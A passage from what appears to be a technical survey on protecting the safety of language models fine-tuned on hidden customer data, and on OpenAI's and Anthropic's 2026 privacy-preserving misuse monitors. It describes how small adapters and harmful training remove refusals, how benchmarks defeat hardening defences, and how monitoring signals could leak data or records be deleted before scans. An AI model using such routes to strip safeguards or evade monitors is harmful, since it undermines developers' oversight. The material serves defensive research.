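| Maths problems | 71.1% → 5.6% | 82.8% → 82.6% |
| General instructions | 74.2% → 6.2% | 43.9% → 45.8% |
| Average | 70.7% → 5.7% | 78.1% → 78.2% |

Accuracy for general instructions is the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model.

With 30% harmful data in the film-review task, the rate of harmful responses was still only 7.3%. The defence also worked on two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B. These tests used eight anchors, but one was enough to reduce the rate to about 6%. Lu and colleagues explain that harmful queries lie close together in the final layer, at an average distance of 2.5 from an anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless ones. When they applied the penalty to earlier layers instead, more than half of the responses remained harmful.

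There are two reasons for caution. The anchors, harmful training examples and test prompts all came from one collection, BeaverTails, although they did not overlap. The penalty also applies only to the hidden state that produces the first token of a reply, so it protects the rest of the reply indirectly.

Safety Anchor suits hidden data well because its squared distance takes only subtractions and multiplications to compute, and the developer doesn't need to show the anchors to the customer. In ordinary training, eight anchors made each run about 7% longer. The increase could be larger under encryption, because every anchor has to go through the encrypted adapter at every step. If an anchor took as long as a training example, eight anchors would add 25% to the time for a batch of 32, and one anchor would add about 3%.

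*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related defence that would be harder to encrypt. It penalises attention heads, the units that distribute a model's attention over the words of a text, when they concentrate more attention on a single token for harmful answers than for refusals. Harmful scores were 5 to 11 points lower on average than with other defences applied during training. But the penalty counts only positive differences, so a protocol would have to compare a hidden number with zero for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B at every training step.

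### Hardening the base model in advance

The developer could also do all the extra work before any customer fine-tunes the model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines two earlier methods of this kind, Vaccine and Booster, into VaccineBooster.

Vaccine shifts the model's internal numbers in the direction that most weakens its refusals, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Booster simulates a small step of harmful training and adjusts the weights so that such a step achieves less. If one step lowers the loss on harmful answers from 3.0 to 2.6, Booster tries to reduce that progress of 0.4. The combined method changes the weights according to

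g = g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the gradient for the safety examples with Vaccine's shift, and g_h and g̃_h are the gradients for harmful answers before and after the simulated step. A training step takes about four times as much computation as usual. But the developer does this only once, on its own unencrypted data, and customers' fine-tuning then runs as before. Of the three kinds of defence, only this one adds nothing to the computation under encryption.

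The evidence that it works is weak. The researchers hardened Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples, and tested it on ten harmful prompts.

| Method | Prompts refused before harmful tuning | Prompts refused afterwards | Moderation score afterwards (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
| Vaccine alone | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |

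The combined method produced the least harmful content but also the fewest refusals. Akram and colleagues note that the difference in refusals isn't statistically significant, and in a second run with identical settings the combined method refused four prompts instead of two. They didn't test an unhardened model or measure task accuracy, so their results can't show how much the hardening helps or how much it affects accuracy on the customer's task.

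Other researchers have made that comparison for Vaccine and Booster separately. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Vaccine reduced the average rate of harmful responses only from 70.7% to 62.5%, and Booster reduced it to 62.3%. Average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.3% with Vaccine and 73.7% with Booster. Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but *SafeTuneBed* also found little benefit. In its tests, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time after training on Alpaca with 30% harmful data, with or without Vaccine.

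Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Antibody* that hardening can fail because the developer does it once and can't adjust it later for a customer who trains for many steps or with a high learning rate. Their defence therefore adds a second stage, which uses the hardened model to identify training examples that look harmful and gives them less weight. A protocol could calculate these weights without revealing the examples, but it would have to do so for every batch.

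### Does a smaller adapter protect the model?

Restricting the adapter to a few layers, a low rank or a soft prompt does not protect a model's refusals, because a very small adapter is enough to remove them. This would be the easiest limit to enforce when the training data is hidden, since the protocol fixes the adapter's size before training starts.

The adapters in Hsu and colleagues' tests had rank 8 and changed only two attention matrices in each layer. They had about 4.2 million trainable weights, equal to 0.06% of the weights in Llama-2-7B. After the researchers trained only the adapters on 100 harmful examples, the model failed to refuse 95.8% of requests, compared with 95.5% when they trained all its weights.

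Lu and colleagues restricted training much further. They used adapters of rank 1, froze one of the two thin matrices at random, and trained only the other. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves 4,096 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training still restored harmful behaviour in every trial.

They also tried to limit how far the weights could move from the base model. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2. A distance limit would therefore stop honest customers before dishonest ones, although it would be easy to check on hidden values.

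A smaller adapter may still reduce accidental damage to safety. *SPQR* (2025) compared ranks of 4, 8 and 16 after harmless tuning of text-to-image models and found that models tuned at higher ranks lost more safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) varied the rank and the choice of layers in four small language models. Its results varied widely with the model, the training settings, the data and the safety test, so a rank that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

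There is less evidence about soft prompts. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same loss of safety with prefix tuning, a similar method that adds trainable vectors at every layer. SecP-Tuning is much more restrictive because it searches over only 500 numbers. But it was tested on a classifier, which had no refusals to lose, so the tests can't show whether the restriction would protect a chat model.

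In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for why small adapters do so much damage. They found that the weight changes that restore refusals lie mostly in a few directions, nearly opposite to the directions of the changes made by harmful training. Even a small adapter can change weights in a few directions.

It also means a repair can be small. Zhang and colleagues trained damaged models for ten passes on one example refusal. For a Llama-3 model tuned on maths problems and 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate fell from 93.6% to 0%, while accuracy on the maths problems stayed at 84.7%. For a Mistral model, the attack success rate fell from 97.0% to 17.3%, below the 23.6% measured before tuning. They also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service with ten examples, the minimum it allows.

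A developer that holds the encrypted adapter on its own server could run this repair at the end of every job. At Rho and colleagues' speed, ten steps would take about ten minutes for their tiny model. The repair results are surprisingly good, given that Qi and colleagues' much larger set of refusal examples only partly protected GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results need independent confirmation before a developer relies on them.

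### Tests by other researchers

The largest independent test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *SafeTuneBed*, covers hardened base models. The researchers subjected 21 open-weight models, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B, to nine kinds of attack. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model, including the hardened ones, scored more than 0.74 under at least one attack.

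Hossain and colleagues also cite a large gap between published claims about such defences and the results of outside tests. Papers often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but when other researchers attack defences of the same kind, the best last for several hundred.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four models by continuing the same harmful training for longer. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs. With Llama-3.1 and the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of every defended model ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The paper concludes that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning instead of preventing it.

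Both tests assume that the attacker can choose how long to train. This is realistic for open-weight models, but in Rho and colleagues' design the developer chooses the learning rate and the number of steps. If a hardened model withstood 300 harmful steps and the developer allowed only 100 per job, the hardening would be enough even if it only delayed the attack. Each job would have to start from the base model, because customers who could continue from an earlier adapter could reach 300 steps over several jobs.

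Such a limit would also restrict honest customers. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up a fifth of the data, and varied the size of the dataset. Larger datasets made the model better at maths but less safe.

Defences applied during training have had less independent testing, and the results are mixed. *SafeTuneBed* tested Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's examples and on the developer's safety examples. On Alpaca with 30% harmful data, Lisa reduced the attack success rate from 38.5% to 18.6%. After training on harmless data, however, attacks on models tuned with Lisa succeeded up to 39% of the time, compared with at most 25% for plain LoRA.

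### Useful tuning that these limits prevent

Safety Anchor keeps a model refusing requests that resemble the developer's anchors, but some customers have good reasons to want those requests answered. A poison information centre needs a model that will discuss lethal doses. The model might also refuse to process material from an organisation like Ayala's, which was training a classifier on violent text. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy on film reviews, news and maths problems, which are far from any harmful query, so their results are little guide to how well the method would work for such customers.

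The developer could remove the anchors about drugs for a poison centre whose identity and purpose it had checked but would have to trust the centre not to use the exception for something else.

Safe LoRA may cause problems for a wider range of customers. It corrects any adapter that has little in common with V, which could happen because the adapter teaches the model a new language or an unusual format. The measured losses are small, at least for summaries. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-3 on harmless summaries alone, the correction lowered its score from 49.0 to 47.6, and Llama-2's score rose slightly. But if a hospital's model turned out worse than expected, neither the hospital nor the developer could easily tell whether the correction or the data was responsible, because the developer can't examine the letters and the hospital can't examine V.

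### Who can enforce the limits

Hossain and colleagues note that defences applied during or after tuning "presuppose centralized control over fine-tuning". In a confidential design, that control depends on who computes the loss and who holds the adapter.

| Design | Safe LoRA | Safety Anchor | Hardened base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho and colleagues: encrypted adapter on the developer's server | Developer can apply it | Developer can add the penalty | Developer also limits the training |
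| Xie and colleagues: loss and adapter secret-shared | Both parties apply it together | Both parties include it in the agreed loss | Both parties agree on the number of steps |
| SecP-Tuning: customer holds the soft prompt | There is no adapter to correct | Customer can leave out the penalty | Servers can limit the number of runs |
| Frery and colleagues: customer holds the adapter | Customer can skip it | Customer can leave out the penalty | Customer can train for longer |

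In the secret-sharing designs, a customer that runs one of the servers could tamper with its share of the corrected adapter, just as it could tamper with a verdict.

If Verifiable Fine-Tuning's training rules included Safety Anchor's penalty, a customer that holds the adapter could prove that it had applied the penalty. But if the base model's weights are public, the customer could also train a second adapter without the penalty and use that one on its own hardware. The developer of such a model can only harden the weights before releasing them, and TamperBench found a successful attack on every hardened model it tested.

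## Misuse monitoring without staff access: OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic introduced systems that check customers' prompts and the models' answers for misuse without letting the companies' own staff read them. They monitor the use of finished models and don't screen fine-tuning data or test tuned models. But apart from Microsoft's private evaluation workspaces, they are the main attempts in commercial service to check content that the company's employees can't see. The checks are fast enough for the largest models because ordinary software reads the text.

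OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar problem with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement popular with banks and hospitals in which the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing them. Automated filters can check a request as it passes through, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned attack.

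### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic at first chose to keep the data itself, announcing in June 2026 that it would store all prompts and responses for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). It had been considering such a change for some time. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists an internal report, completed by 2 April, on how new retention rules could improve its safeguards.

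Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular, and many regulated companies found that they couldn't use the models under it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that these companies would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative. Until it was ready, eligible customers could again use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

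### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system compares related requests over time, using content that stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI staff have no copy of those keys.

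In both cases, OpenAI's automated systems analyse the content and then, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, discard it. If they find a problem, OpenAI receives only the activity's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can look up the requests in its own records. A customer who appeals can send OpenAI the relevant material.

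A hospital wrongly accused of misuse would have to reveal the disputed text or accept the decision, as would the owner of an encrypted training file that fails a check. OpenAI hasn't explained how it would confirm that the text a customer sends is the text its software flagged.

The rule that staff don't see content has one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as possible cases for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention. A protocol based on homomorphic encryption or secret sharing could allow this review only if the parties had agreed in advance that the protocol would reveal flagged images.

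iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, a report from a Russian technology site, dates the start of the rollout to September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month but doesn't appear to have published one by late November. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that, until the paper appeared, outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim to trace patterns across requests without anyone at the company reading them. That objection still stands.

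### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), as a public beta on 23 November. The 30-day rule still applies to Mythos and Fable, but customers can now keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three separate options for customers: storing the data themselves, holding the encryption keys, and having software do the entire review, with no Anthropic employee involved. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of them, though customers pay their cloud providers for storage and data transfers.

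The monitoring software looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities. It also looks for stolen credentials, which are hard to detect one request at a time because a thief's requests can look like an employee's. According to Metz, the software runs on the cloud provider's systems and occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored records.

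A suspicious pattern produces a Safety Case, a report that the customer's security team can retrieve. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* lists its contents as harm categories, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The report contains no prompts or answers. On Anthropic's own platform, the security team has seven calendar days to review the flagged transcripts and report back.

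In its September announcement, Anthropic said the flags go directly to customers. Metz reports that in the beta, Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the related data. Abdullahi calls what Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata" but doesn't list the fields.

The customer's staff can't read the stored records directly either, according to Anthropic's documentation as reported in Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). These records can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and answers. A security team investigating a case presumably has to match the transcript IDs with its own logs.

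This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using its account, a rogue employee or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. It works less well when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, because the customer's own staff investigate the alert. Anthropic would then have to rely on its own alert and its knowledge of the customer. For fine-tuning, the main concern is a customer who deliberately submits harmful data, so the developer has to receive at least part of the verdict.

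### Private Inference and enclaves

Private Safety Processing protects records after the model has answered. OpenAI's Private Inference is supposed to hide the prompt and answer from OpenAI during processing as well. OpenAI introduced it at its developer conference on 29 September. On 25 November, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers was testing it. OpenAI hasn't given a date for general release, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026).

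The service runs in enclaves, whose memory the operator can't read. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks the enclave through a process called attestation. In a typical design, this works as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program loaded into the enclave.
2. The program creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key inside the enclave.
3. The processor signs the hash and the public key with a signing key that the hardware maker built into the chip.
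4. The customer's software verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved program. If they match, it encrypts the prompt with the public key.

If OpenAI changed even one line of the program, the hash would be different and the customer's software would not send the prompt. Enclaves can also protect the developer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that a proprietary model can stay locked until the enclave in the processor and GPU has passed attestation. A developer could therefore run its model on someone else's hardware without exposing the weights.

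Faisal describes Private Safety Processing as a companion to Private Inference. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't specify where the monitoring software runs. If a prompt is readable only inside an enclave, monitoring software that reads it has to run there too, unless the customer keeps a copy that the software can decrypt elsewhere.

### What the customer has to trust

None of these systems offers the protection of homomorphic encryption or secret sharing, because some program has to read the text. The systems don't use those methods because the computation would be too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a system for running language models in enclaves, describes the overhead of cryptographic methods as still impractical for large language models.

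| System | What reads the text | What keeps everyone else out | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's monitoring software | Customer's keys and OpenAI's access controls | Category and severity |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic's monitoring software | Customer's keys and the provider's access controls | An alert and metadata |
| Private Inference | The model, inside an enclave | Hardware and verified code | Whatever the approved code releases |
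| Homomorphic encryption (Rho and colleagues) | Nothing on the server | Customer's key | Nothing, since only the customer can decrypt a verdict |
| Secret sharing with a built-in check | No single server | Servers that don't collude | The agreed verdict |

A customer-held key protects the records from anyone who copies the files without it. But the monitoring software can't scan the records unless the customer lets it use the key. The customer can withdraw that permission later. An audit log can show when the software used the key but not what it did with the decrypted text, so the customer has to rely on the provider's promise that no employee can see the text and no copy remains.

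An enclave lets the customer check part of that promise. The hash shows which program is running, but the customer still needs the source code or an auditor to learn what that program does. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that such services don't provide true guarantees the way end-to-end encryption does. Users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

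Limiting the developer to a short signal doesn't remove the need to inspect the program. In an invented example, the signal can name one of 13 categories and one of three severities, so each scan has 40 possible results, including no signal. A program written to leak data could encode a customer's 16-digit card number in the results of ten scans, because 40¹⁰ is slightly more than 10¹⁶. A limit on the number of signals would slow the leak, but only an inspection could establish that the program doesn't leak data this way.

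The developer also has to trust the customer. If the records are stored in the customer's account, a dishonest administrator could delete some of them before a scan. The developer could detect this by keeping a hash of every record, as with a commitment to a training file. Neither company explains in its announcement how it handles missing records.

### What remains undisclosed

Anthropic argues that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security notes that it hasn't justified 30 days in particular. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed how much past traffic the software considers at once. An attack spread over a longer period might escape notice, and customers can't judge how long that period would have to be. Anthropic may have a good reason to keep the figure secret, since publishing it would help attackers.

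There are no published error rates for either system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* points out that OpenAI has revealed little about how it will handle false positives. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* notes that the ability of Anthropic's system to detect abuse and avoid false alarms remains to be tested at larger scale.

These gaps matter more when nobody at the developer can look at the flagged text and correct a mistake.

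The companies themselves haven't settled some of the problems. In the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of privacy infrastructure, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

### Screening a fine-tuning job in an enclave

Neither company appears to have announced a version of these systems that screens fine-tuning jobs, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. The smallest extension would be to monitor how people use tuned models, since the same software could process the prompts and answers. Screening the training file would require larger changes.

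The system would first have to cover files. On Anthropic's platform, EFS covers requests sent through the Messages API, the interface for ordinary prompts and answers. Abdullahi's list of exclusions includes uploads through the Files API and workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. An American hospital with such a workspace couldn't use EFS even for its prompts.

The check would also have to finish before anyone could use the tuned model. A Safety Case can go unanswered for up to seven days, and in that time a customer could send the model many harmful requests. But a training file is in one way easier to check than a month of conversations, because it arrives complete. The software can read all the examples together and then delete them. The developer would need to keep only the verdicts, to identify customers whose files repeatedly fail.

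Finally, the training would have to run on hardware where the developer's staff can't read the data. Otherwise, staff could read the data during training even though the check was private. A single program inside an enclave could do both the check and the training. The hospital would verify the enclave and send it the encrypted letters. The program would run a classifier over them and report any failure as a category and a severity. If the letters passed, it would train the adapter, run the developer's test prompts on the tuned model, and encrypt the finished adapter so that only an approved enclave could load it.

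Checking the file and training on it inside an enclave would avoid several difficulties of the cryptographic designs. The same program would do both, so the customer couldn't swap files in between. The enclave could also sign the verdict, which would prevent the customer from changing a fail to a pass. For a closed model, the developer's weights could stay hidden from the customer.

The program could also let Egler and colleagues' auditing agent read the letters. The agent's language model would then have to run in an enclave too, and the program would have to withhold the agent's written explanation from the developer, since it might quote a patient's record.

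If the classifier is part of the program that the processor hashes, each customer has to approve every new version, because it changes the hash. A developer that updated its classifier weekly would need 52 approvals a year from each customer. The developer could keep the hash the same by loading the classifier separately, but then an independent body would have to inspect and sign each version, as in the proposal for classifiers inside a cryptographic protocol.
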